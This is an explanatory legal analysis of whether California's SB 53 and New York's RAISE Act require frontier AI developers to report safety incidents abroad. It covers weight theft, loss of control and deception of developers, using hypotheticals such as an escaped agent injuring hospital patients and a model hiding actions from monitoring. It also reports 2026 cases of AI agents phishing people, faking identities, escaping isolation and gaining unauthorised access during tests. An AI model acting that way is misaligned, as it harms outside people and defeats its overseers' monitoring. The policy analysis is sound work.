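# Do California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act Require Reports of AI Safety Incidents Abroad?

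## The two state laws and the case they leave unclear

California and New York have each passed a law that requires developers of the most compute-intensive artificial intelligence models to report serious safety incidents involving those models to a state agency. California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known by its bill number, SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten one on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois also has a frontier AI law that starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York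 Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

Besides reporting incidents, the biggest developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a written account of how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, explains that lawmakers who regulate AI too early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is an attempt to get better evidence before lawmakers decide. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

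Some of that evidence may be in other countries. Neither law has a provision on foreign laboratories, and it is not obvious from either text whether a company abroad that loses control of its own model must report the incident to either state.

### Who has to report

New York copied most of California's wording in the March 2026 rewrite, so one explanation of the basic terms covers both states. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's analysis, traces the change to a memorandum Hochul issued when she signed the first version. She objected that the bill put broad obligations on large models "without adequate specificity", and she had already agreed with the legislature to amend it. But New York kept its own scope clause, which limits the act to models with some link to the state.

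Both laws start from the "foundation model", an AI model that learned from a broad data set, gives general rather than specialised output, and can adapt to many tasks, such as the models behind well-known chatbots. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and whatever the developer adds later, such as fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) or reinforcement learning (training by reward). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning therefore qualifies, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26, though neither stage would exceed the threshold alone.

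Training produces a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. These weights are stored in files. Anyone who copies the files has the model and can run it on other machines without the monitoring and restrictions the developer put around it.

A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. Computing power that the person intends to use counts as well as power already used, so a company can become a frontier developer months before it finishes a model and long before it offers one to anybody. "Person" includes companies, and the list in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that New York's act doesn't cover a laboratory run directly by a government. Companies that only use, host or build on somebody else's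 model are not frontier developers, as DWT points out. A hospital or a cloud provider may be the first to see damage from a model, but the duty to report falls on whoever trained it.

Both laws place extra duties on a "large frontier developer", defined as one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large developers must publish the framework and send the state regular summaries of certain risk assessments. The duty to report incidents also applies to smaller frontier developers. An analysis for a committee of the California Assembly described it as falling on any frontier model developer, although both laws allow fines only against large ones.

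The duty to report incidents does not depend on whether a developer has deployed its model. To "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party, unless this is done mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it. Some other duties do depend on deployment. For example, a developer must publish a transparency report, with the model's release date and intended uses, before or when it deploys a new model. Both legislatures plainly had undeployed models in mind too, since a large developer must submit summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal use*, by default every three months.

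"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning here. It is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model, including merely storing it, will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share value does not count toward the billion. The model must also be doing one of three things in that incident:

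- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

### What goes into a report, and by when

The reportable event is a "critical safety incident". The term covers theft of model weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control over a model and deception by a model, each only under certain conditions.

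In California the report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which takes confidential submissions through an online portal described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In September, Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reported the office's first full-time hire. In November the office opened registration for large developers, who have until 1 January 2027 to sign up.

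In California, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" an incident to report it to Cal OES. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), it has 72 hours from either determining that an incident has occurred or learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that one has. New York took the 72 hours and the reasonable-belief trigger from an earlier print of its own bill, the New York State Senate's S. 6953-A, rather than from California, though that print sent the reports to the state's homeland security division.

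Suppose a developer finds strong signs of an incident on 1 March and confirms it on 10 March. New York's deadline would be 4 March, before the developer confirmed the incident. California's would be 16 or 25 March, because SB 53 does not define "discovering" and a lawyer could argue that the developer discovered the incident on 1 March or on 10 March.

If a developer discovers that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency with jurisdiction. That authority need not be Cal OES or the New York office, and for an emergency abroad it could well be the police there. Wiley Rein's lawyers read New York's 24-hour notice as an addition to the 72-hour report. On that reading, a developer that has called the police still has to file the report.

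The report itself can be very short. Both states list the same four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a "short and plain statement" describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

The list does not include where the incident happened or the country where the developer trained or ran the model. A report could therefore cover all four items without telling the agency whether the incident happened in the United States or abroad. New York's office could fix this because the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* lets it write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after an incident. Cal OES does not have such broad rulemaking power, according to DWT.

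A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. Each agency must review developers' reports and may also review reports from members of the public, who can use the same channel. In both states, a developer can instead follow a federal reporting rule that the agency has designated as at least equivalent. New York would still require copies of whatever the developer sent to the federal authorities, but SB 53 would not.

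Both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws. Instead, each must produce an annual public summary of anonymised, aggregated information, California from 1 January 2027 and New York from 1 January 2028. These summaries might show whether any incidents, at home or abroad, have been reported, but as of December 2026 none has been published.

California may soon widen these duties. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an executive order of 18 September 2026 in which Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on expanded incident reporting, among other things. Two months later, his office announced "next steps" on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

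### A laboratory abroad

It helps to fix the facts of a foreign incident before applying either law to it. Suppose that a private company outside the United States has trained a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^26 operations. The company uses the model only internally. It has no office, no customer and no server in California or New York. Three things then go wrong:

- **Event A.** An intruder copies the model's weights.
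- **Event B.** An agent, meaning a copy of the model that carries out tasks on computers by itself, escapes its operators' control and disrupts a hospital in a foreign country. Patients are injured.
- **Event C.** The model hides its actions from the laboratory's monitoring.

The company is invented, but the events are plausible. Ziosi and colleagues note that AI models have already found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The facts about the company rule out easy answers. At three times the threshold, its model is clearly a frontier model. Because the company is private, it fits New York's definition of a person. An office in San Francisco or a paying customer in Buffalo would connect the company to one of the states, but it has neither.

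Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want incident reports when models cause serious harm within their own borders. In these events the only people hurt are abroad, and neither Cal OES nor the New York office can do much for a foreign hospital. But a state may still want to know about them, because someone holding stolen weights can run the model against targets in any country, and a model that deceives its developer may be a warning about other models trained in similar ways. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it found that timely reports keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety", a description that could fit all three events. That finding explains why reports are useful, but it does not settle who has to send them.

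One of four separate questions about the company is whether each event is of a reportable kind. The answer depends on how each law defines a critical safety incident, and it should be much the same in both states because their definitions are nearly identical. The definitions can leave domestic incidents uncovered too. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not covered a hack involving OpenAI, a company based in San Francisco.

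An event can meet the definition of a safety incident without the company owing the state a report, because the law must also apply to the developer and the model. The two states may differ on whether it does, since New York's law has a scope clause and California's has nothing similar.

Even if the company owes a report, a court may be unable to fine it for failing to file one. The attorney general of California or New York would have to sue in a court with jurisdiction over the company, and applying the law would have to fall within the constitutional limits on a state's power to regulate conduct outside its borders.

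The last question, whether the state could find out, is factual. Both developers and the public can file reports, so an agency might hear of an event that nobody had to disclose. It might also never learn of an incident that a developer was required to report within days. If the agency receives no reports of incidents abroad, it cannot tell from that alone whether no incident occurred, an incident fell outside the law, or a developer chose not to report one.

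## Which thefts, losses of control and deceptions must be reported

Both states list the same four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to the weights of a frontier model, or unauthorised changes to them or copying of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
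- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its own developer's controls or monitoring, under two further conditions.

Only deception can be reportable before anyone is hurt or anything is destroyed.

### Theft and loss of control

Weight theft is reportable only if it leads to injury, so a developer has nothing to report if a thief copies the files and does nothing with them. This condition is easy to miss. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a 2025 summary by the forum user tlevin, includes it only in the longer version. A press release on the California State Senate website from Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, gave "loss of model control" as an example of a reportable incident without mentioning injury.

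The injury can be as minor as one person's broken wrist. Both laws use the term "serious injury" to define catastrophic risk but "bodily injury" here, and they set no minimum number of victims.

The report can also come long after the theft. Suppose an intruder copies a laboratory's weights on 3 March. On 20 June somebody uses the copy to attack a water plant, injuring two workers. The laboratory learns on 1 July that the attacker used its model. It owed no report in March, when the authorities could still have warned likely targets. Its deadline to report is 4 July in New York and 16 July in California, about four months after the theft. If the laboratory never connects the attack with its model, it may never file a report.

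Neither law defines "loss of control". The phrase could cover an agent that copies itself to outside servers, or one that ignores a stop command for ten minutes. It is also unclear whose control matters, but the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading the control of its "developer or user", which suggests that losing either one's control would count. These gaps matter less because the injury condition excludes most of the doubtful cases. An agent that operated outside anyone's control for a month and deleted a bank's records would not meet this part of the definition if nobody was physically hurt.

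### Catastrophic harm

The most natural reading is that a catastrophic risk materialises only when an event causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, which are the thresholds in the term's definition. A lawyer could argue that ten deaths in an attack that might have killed thousands are also harm from a catastrophic risk, although they fall short of the outcome the definition describes.

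Even on the strict reading, this category covers events that the rules on theft and loss of control leave out, including enormous property damage with no injuries and misuse by people authorized to use the model. If a customer releases a nerve agent with expert-level help from a model and 60 people die, the developer must report the deaths, even though nobody stole the weights or lost control of the model.

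The definition covers risks from a developer's "storage" of a model, so a developer cannot avoid it by arguing that it was only storing the weights when they were stolen. If someone uses the stolen copy in a cyberattack that does $2 billion of damage without hurting anyone, the lack of injury rules out the weight-theft category. Whether the attack counts as catastrophic harm depends on who directed it.

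The developer must report a cyberattack by a stolen model if the model chose its targets and broke in by itself, because it then acted with "no meaningful human oversight". An attack in which the thief directed every step does not fit that description. It also does not count as a loss of control, because the definition requires the *model* to evade its developer's control, and here the thief took it. So a $2 billion attack that a person directed using stolen weights could fall outside both categories.

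Both laws also exclude information that people could get in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, and harm that a model did in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. They also exclude lawful activity of "the federal government". Neither law has a matching exclusion for foreign governments, so a foreign army's use of a model would not be exempt just because it was lawful in that country.

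### Deception

The laws do not require a victim for deception to be reportable, but the model must deceive its own developer in order to subvert that developer's controls or monitoring. A model that lies to a customer or fools a customer's monitoring software does not qualify. A model that misleads its developer by inventing a citation does not qualify either, because it has not got around any safeguard.

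The deception must take place outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers build such evaluations, and without this exception a good testing programme would lead to frequent reports. The exception does not seem to cover deception during tests designed for other purposes, such as a model disabling a log during a test of its chemistry knowledge.

Last, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither law gives a baseline for the increase. It could be the developer's most recent risk assessment, or the risk from a similar model that does not deceive anyone. Under the first baseline, a developer that had already rated its model as very dangerous could argue that the deception only confirmed what it knew. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and if it files no report, the agency has little chance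 to disagree.

### The three incidents abroad

None of the four categories is limited to a place. The definitions refer to death, bodily injury and property without adding "in this state" or "of a resident". New York's legislature wrote "in New York State" into its separate scope clause, so it could have limited the events or the victims in the same way. Under the definitions alone, an injury to a patient in Lagos counts as much as one to a patient in Los Angeles. The three events below don't address the separate question of whether either law applies to the laboratory.

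Event A, in which an intruder copies the laboratory's weights, is not yet a critical safety incident. It would become one if somebody used the copy and a person was hurt as a result. The copying itself might also qualify if the intruder was a frontier model that broke in without human supervision, because both laws count intangible property and a leading model's weights may be worth more than $1 billion. A human intruder's copying would not meet the definition of catastrophic harm, which requires a frontier model to do the harmful thing. Even if the intruder was a model, a court would have to decide whether copying a file is "loss of" property when the owner keeps the original.

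Event B fits the definition of loss of control, since the escaped agent disrupted a hospital and patients were hurt. Any dispute would probably be about whether the agent caused the injuries. If the agent switched off a ventilator, it clearly did. If an ambulance had to drive to another hospital and the patient got worse on the way, the laboratory might argue that the illness caused the injury. Event B would also count as catastrophic harm if more than 50 patients died or suffered serious injuries.

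Whether Event C must be reported depends on details that the case leaves open. The model hid its actions from the laboratory's monitoring, which meets the requirements for deception and its target. An increased risk of catastrophe would be hard to show if the model was hiding a shortcut in a routine programming task. But if it was hiding that it had copied itself to outside servers, the laboratory would have to report the incident even though nobody was hurt. The laboratory would not have to report the event if it had set up the situation to see whether the model would deceive it.

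### How the definition shrank

SB 53 had a much wider definition in the summer of 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes the bill at that time. The table compares that draft with the law as passed, including the separate definition in the law's whistleblower chapter.

| Event | July 2025 draft | Reporting duty as passed | Whistleblower chapter as passed |
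|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, change to or copying of weights | Always counts | Needs death or bodily injury | Needs death, bodily injury or property damage |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Loss of control | Needs death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Needs death or bodily injury | Needs death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer outside a test designed to elicit it | Always counts | Needs materially increased catastrophic risk | Needs materially increased catastrophic risk |

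At the July hearing the committee proposed adding a fifth kind of incident, which the final law does not include. A developer would have had to report when a model first reached one of the developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk, so the state would have learned about a dangerous model before the model caused any harm.

The injury condition for weight theft was added on 5 September, according to Winshell's San Francisco Public Press article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). Wiener's spokesman told Winshell that the September changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but Wiener's office would not say who had asked for particular edits. A second analysis by the Assembly committee, also titled *SB 53* (2025) and dated 11 September, lists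 the limitation to incidents that "actually result in harm" among changes made "to address opposition concerns".

The opponents had a point about scope. Under the July wording, an employee who opened a weights file without permission would have caused a reportable incident, even if the weights never left the company. In a letter reproduced in the July analysis, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups objected to "vague triggers", said that developers cannot sensibly report on incidents in systems that other companies run, and asked for more time to investigate. An injury is much easier to recognise than an increase in risk, and an agency new to the subject might prefer a few serious reports to many trivial ones.

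Critics reply that the injury condition defeats the purpose of a warning. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with threats to civilisation, told Winshell that copying weights should be a "huge, huge red flag" because it leads to the injuries. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored the bill, pointed out that someone with full control of a stolen model can train away its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* says the purpose of incident reporting is to let governments intervene before incidents "escalate into catastrophic outcomes".

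The critics have the better argument on weight theft. A government can do most about stolen weights in the first days, but the law doesn't require the developer to report the theft until someone has been harmed. The legislature could have excluded trivial cases more precisely, for example by requiring a report only if a copy had left the developer's systems. New York's original bill covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", and a spokesman for its author told Winshell that this could include events that had not yet led to harm. The March 2026 rewrite replaced that test with California's definition.

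The whistleblower chapter of SB 53 does not fill the gap, although its definition of weight theft covers thefts that cause property damage and applies to all foundation models, regardless of the computing power used to train them. The chapter uses the term "critical safety incident" only to identify the employees it covers, who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. It protects them when they disclose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. A later article in the San Francisco Public Press described the protection as extending to four types of critical safety incident, but the enacted text does not define protected disclosures that way.

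The California Legislature included property damage in one of the bill's two definitions of weight theft and left it out of the other. A court interpreting the duty to report would therefore have little reason to read property damage into it.

### Whose incident it is

A frontier developer must report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If someone steals the weights of a developer's model and injures people with them, that developer must report it. A rival that hears about the theft has no duty to tell either state. Neither does the thief or the cloud company whose servers held the files, unless one of them is also a frontier developer and the model is its own.

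The trade groups asked the legislature to say that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated party has substantially modified the model, but the enacted text has no such exemption. If the thief in Event A retrains the model to remove its refusals and then hurts someone with it, the theft of the weights has still resulted in an injury, and the laboratory must report it. The act published by the New York State Senate preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm. That argument might help in a lawsuit over the injuries, but it does not remove the duty to report.

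A thief who retrains a stolen model could in principle become a frontier developer too, if the thief "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. The laboratory used 3 × 10^26 operations to train the model. Suppose the thief uses another 2 × 10^24 to remove the safeguards. The model's total is now 3.02 × 10^26, well above the threshold, but the thief's share is only 2% of the threshold. If only the thief's own computing counts, the thief is not a frontier developer, and would have to use, or intend to use, more than a third as much computing as the laboratory did to become one.

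The thief's own computing is the better measure of whether the thief is a frontier developer, although the laws can be read differently. They include "the original training run" in the count for a model that somebody later modifies, and they do not say that the same person must have carried out both stages. But if the original run counted toward the total of anyone who modified the model, a student who fine-tuned a freely available frontier model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer. That result is hard to reconcile with the California Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

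The answer is less clear when the thief is a rival frontier laboratory. The rival is already a frontier developer because of the models it trained, so the question is whether the stolen model is now one of "its" frontier models. It probably isn't, because the laws define developers by what they train, and the rival would be unlikely to file a report either way.

### Imminent danger

The 24-hour notice also began with the July 2025 hearing. In its analysis, the committee questioned whether the attorney general, who was then supposed to receive California's reports, was the right authority to respond quickly. Wiener agreed to an amendment under which developers would alert law enforcement to imminent threats. The committee gave the example of a developer detecting that its model has helped develop a bioweapon.

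That example no longer fits the law very well, because the 24-hour duty applies only to dangers from "a critical safety incident". There may be no harm until someone releases the bioweapon. If nobody stole the weights and the model did what its user asked, none of the four categories applies.

The same problem arises with Event A. Suppose the laboratory learns that the thief plans to use the weights in an attack on a power station tomorrow. Under the July wording, the theft alone would have been a critical safety incident, and the laboratory would have had to warn somebody within 24 hours. Under the final wording, the theft is not an incident until the attack injures someone. Because the legislature added the injury condition in September, the emergency notice rarely applies before the first injury, except in cases of deception. The committee's September analysis still repeats the bioweapon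 example. Any sensible developer would give a warning, and other laws may require one, but these two acts do not clearly do so.

The notice would work better for Event B, where the agent has already injured patients and may injure more. Neither law requires the "appropriate" authority to be American, so the laboratory could tell the local police or that country's cyber security agency.

Telling a foreign authority probably does not replace the report to the state. Both laws make the ordinary duty to report "subject to" the paragraph on imminent danger, which could mean that the emergency notice replaces the ordinary report. The opening summary of the September analysis also describes the deadline as 15 days "unless" there is an imminent threat. But its fuller explanation is that developers who have alerted law enforcement "would then still have 15 days" to report to Cal OES. Wiley Rein likewise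 reads New York's notice as an additional requirement. This reading makes more sense, because otherwise the state might never hear about the most urgent incidents. If both laws applied to the laboratory in Event B, it would therefore have to report to each state as well as give the emergency notice.

### A test in Britain

An incident in July 2026 shows how much the definitions leave out, even when the developer is Californian. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, was assessing the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, made by the San Francisco company Anthropic. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "sustained, unsanctioned action" by AI agents against real people and organisations. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, records 19 instances between 25 and 28 July, across 122 attempts at two hacking challenges.

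Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the agents tried to put malicious code into an open-source software project and invented online identities to win people's trust. They also sent phishing emails to real developers without any human telling them to, according to the news site The Record. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was running without its usual cyber safeguards for the test and that AISI had deliberately given it internet access. A developer on the project rejected the malicious code, and AISI found no real-world harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

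The incident does not qualify as weight theft or loss of control because nobody was hurt, regardless of how well the institute controlled its agents. It also caused no catastrophic damage. It did involve deception, which *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, October 2026) called "a severe form of dishonesty". But the fake identities were aimed at people outside Anthropic, and the law requires deception against the developer, to subvert the developer's own controls or monitoring. Since AISI was running the test, even successful deception of AISI's monitoring would not obviously count.

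The exception for tests might not have helped Anthropic if the model had deceived it, because AISI designed the evaluation to measure hacking skill, not to elicit deception of a developer. Axios reported that the researchers were not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. That uncertainty should not affect the exception, which depends on what the testers designed the evaluation to elicit rather than on what the model believed.

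The model's beliefs matter more to whether catastrophic risk increased. The UK AI Security Institute (October 2026), in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, found that in a replay the model attacked just as often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person. That is worrying, and one could reasonably call it evidence of a more dangerous model, but it counts under these laws only if the model was also deceiving Anthropic.

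So Anthropic probably did not have to report the test to California. New York's act was not yet in force. The test took place in Britain, but the same conduct in San Francisco would also have fallen outside the definition of a critical safety incident, as the hack involving OpenAI did. Anthropic also disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during other tests. A later Anthropic assessment counted four such incidents, in which Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Unauthorised access to a computer is not in itself a critical safety incident, wherever the computer is.

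A small change in the British facts would have produced a reportable event. If the developer had accepted the malicious code and it had caused a hospital's software to fail, injuring a patient, that would probably have been a loss of control causing bodily injury. Anthropic, which trained the model, would have had to report it, but AISI, which was running the model at the time, would not.

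## New York: the model must have a link to the state

Section 1425 of New York's General Business Law limits the RAISE Act by location: it covers a frontier model only if people "are" developing or deploying it, or it is "operating", at least "in part" within the state (New York State Senate, 2026). The clause lists the three links as "developed, deployed, or operating". The first version of the act used the same wording (DLA Piper, 2025).

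Any one of the three links is enough because the clause joins them with "or", and the link can be small because the clause says "in part". The clause describes the model and sets no condition on where an incident happens, where the victims live or where the developer has its offices. If a foreign company sells access to a model in New York and that model escapes control and injures a patient in Lagos, the company must report the injury to the New York office.

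The model in the test case, which the company trained and uses only outside New York, has none of the three links. New York therefore does not require the company to report the theft, the hospital disruption or the deception.

Each of a developer's models needs its own link to New York. Suppose a company sells an older model in New York and keeps a newer one on its own servers abroad. If the newer model injures someone, the act does not cover that model just because the older one has customers in New York. The answer is less clear if the two are versions of one model. The rules on transparency reports mention "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", which suggests that a model can change substantially and still count as the same model. A company that sells one version in New York might therefore have to report an incident abroad involving an unreleased version.

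### Developed

The act defines "deploy" but not "developed" or "operating", so a court would start from their ordinary meanings. Training is part of developing a model. Suppose a foreign laboratory rents computing power for a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and 5% of the run takes place on servers near Albany. Those servers perform 1.5 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold for a frontier model. But the threshold applies to the model's total training, and only part of the development has to take place in New York, so the act would cover the model. If its cloud provider moves work between data centres, the laboratory might not know that any of the training took place in New York, and section 1425 has no exception for developers who don't know.

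New York may not gain much capacity for such training soon. Spangler reported that Hochul signed an executive order in July 2026 that stops construction of large data centres for a year.

A harder case is a laboratory whose servers are all abroad but which has one engineer in New York writing code for the training run. Her work probably brings the model within the act, because people who design a product and write its code are developing it in the ordinary sense. The legislature used the narrower word "trained" elsewhere in the act, which suggests that "developed" covers more than the computation. Read literally, the act would also cover a model if a visiting researcher fixed one bug in its code from a New York hotel. A court might ignore so slight a contribution, but the act sets no minimum that would tell a developer where the line is. An engineer who maintained only the company's payroll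 system would not count, because she would not be developing any part of the model.

Storing a model in New York probably doesn't bring it within the act, because section 1425 doesn't mention storage, although the definition of catastrophic risk does. A foreign laboratory could therefore keep a backup copy of its weights in a New York data centre without being covered, as long as nobody ran the model there. If a thief stole that copy and used it to hurt someone in another country, the laboratory could argue that it owed New York no report, even though the theft happened in New York.

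### Deployed

Under the act, a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to third parties "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", as it does by publishing the weights for anyone to download. If people in New York can download the weights, the developer has deployed the model there in part, arguably even before anyone in the state downloads them. Once someone in Albany runs the model on her own computer, the model is also operating in the state.

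A foreign laboratory with no paying customers can therefore fall under the act by publishing a model's weights. It would then have to report incidents with that model in any country. If a company in Jakarta ran the model as an agent and lost control of it, injuring someone, the laboratory's time to report would start when it learned enough to reasonably believe this had happened.

If a foreign laboratory sells access to its model but blocks connections from the United States, a New Yorker might still get around the block with software that hides his location. That shouldn't count as deploying the model in New York, because deploying is something the developer does, and this developer tried not to make its model available there. The laboratory's position would be weaker if it accepted payments from thousands of cards with New York billing addresses and left the accounts open. At some point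 it would be making the model available to those customers, whatever its terms of service say.

The definition of "deploy" excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer that lets a testing firm in Manhattan probe its model over the internet has not deployed it. If the firm instead runs a copy on its own machines in Manhattan, the model is operating in New York in the ordinary sense of the word. The developer could reply that the legislature excluded evaluation on purpose, and that a court should not read "operating" to cover it. But the exclusion also lets a developer send its model out for testing without first publishing a transparency report, and that purpose doesn't require an exemption for a model that is running in the state.

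### Operating

A model can operate in New York without outside users, so the act covers a model that a developer runs only for itself on servers there. Such models can also cause incidents. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes a July 2026 test of OpenAI agents, most of which ran on a research model that the company had not released. The agents were supposed to stay isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate, gained access to the internet together and coordinated a hack of another company.

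If agents like these run on servers in one place and break into computers in another, it is unclear whether the model operates only where the servers are or also wherever its actions take effect. A delivery company operates in New York in the second sense if it serves customers there from a warehouse in New Jersey. A legislature concerned about the safety of New Yorkers might well have meant that sense.

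The wording fits the first reading better. If a model operated wherever it had effects, almost every model with users in New York would be operating there, and the word "deployed" would add very little. But the first reading has an odd result: the act would cover a patient in Lagos injured by a model on sale in New York, but not a patient in Buffalo injured over the internet by a model running entirely abroad. If the escaped agent in Event B copied itself to a server in New York and ran there, the act would cover it under either reading.

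Suppose the thief in Event A rents a server in New York and runs the laboratory's stolen model on it. Section 1425 requires the model to be "operating" in the state but does not specify who must operate it, so running the model on that server is enough. The legislature named the developer when it wanted to limit a rule to the developer's own acts, as in section 1428, which says that "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without registering. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* paraphrases the scope clause with "operated", which leaves more room than the enacted "operating" to argue that the developer must be the operator.

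On that reading, the act covers the laboratory because the thief chose a server in New York. If the stolen copy then injures someone, in New York or anywhere else, the laboratory must report the theft. The laboratory would object that it did nothing in New York and could not have prevented any of this. That objection is reasonable, but it is stronger as a constitutional argument than as an argument about the act's wording. The state would also have a practical reason to want the report, since its police could seize the server.

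### Incidents before a model reaches New York

Suppose a foreign laboratory loses control of its model on 1 February 2027, and a person is injured. The laboratory confirms the incident on 3 February. On 1 September it begins selling access to the same model in New York.

The act applies to models that "are" developed, deployed or operating in the state. On one reading, the link must exist when the duty to report would arise. The laboratory then does not have to report the incident, because the act did not apply to this model when the 72 hours ran out on 6 February, and the laboratory's arrival in New York does not start a new period. On the other reading, the link only has to exist when somebody applies the act. The laboratory then must report the incident once the model is deployed in New York on 1 September, because the duty covers "any critical safety incident" pertaining to the model,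 with no cut-off date for earlier incidents.

The second reading would help the New York office most, but it doesn't fit the deadline, because the laboratory's time to report would have ended almost seven months before it had any duty to report. A court would have to invent another starting point for the deadline, such as the first day of sales, so the first reading is better.

Even on the first reading, the laboratory would have to report the February incident if it learned of the injury only in October, because its 72 hours would start then. Developers would therefore have to report old incidents they had just discovered, but not those they had known about for months.

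Other duties narrow that gap a little. When a large developer deploys a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If a developer knew that its model had subverted the developer's monitoring in February, it would take a legal risk by claiming in September that the model had never done so.

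The present tense also can make it unclear whether a model keeps its link to New York after it leaves the state. "Are developed" can describe current work, or it can describe origin, as in "these shoes are made in Italy". On the first reading, a model trained in New York loses that link when training ends. On the second, it keeps the link even after the developer has moved everything abroad. The second reading makes more sense here, since a model can cause harm long after its training. "Operating" can only describe the present, so a model whose only link was a New York server loses it when the server stops running the model.

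### Laboratories that governments run

A laboratory inside a foreign ministry or army would probably not have to report incidents, even if it offered its model to New Yorkers, because only a nongovernmental "person" can be a frontier developer. The definition of "person" in New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) lists corporations and joint ventures before "any other nongovernmental organization", and the word "other" implies that the corporations and joint ventures must also be nongovernmental.

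State-owned companies are harder to classify. A court could look at legal form and treat any corporation as a person, whoever owns its shares. Or it could look at control and treat a company as governmental if a ministry appoints its directors and gives it orders. Legal form is probably the better test for a company that sells its products commercially, because the list includes corporations without any condition on ownership, and a control test would exempt some commercial laboratories from duties that their private competitors have.

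A government may also hire a private company to train a frontier model. Training the model makes the company a frontier developer, but it has to report only incidents that involve "its" models, and it could argue that the model belongs to the government.

Section 1426 exempts academic research on AI models by accredited colleges and universities, but only those "in New York state". A private university abroad that trained a frontier model as academic research and published the weights would therefore have to report incidents, although Columbia University would not.

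### The disclosure statement

Large developers register by filing a disclosure statement. Under New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model even partly in New York unless it has filed one and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement must include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business;
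- the addresses of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its major owners;
- three contacts, who must receive inquiries from the office and other government bodies.

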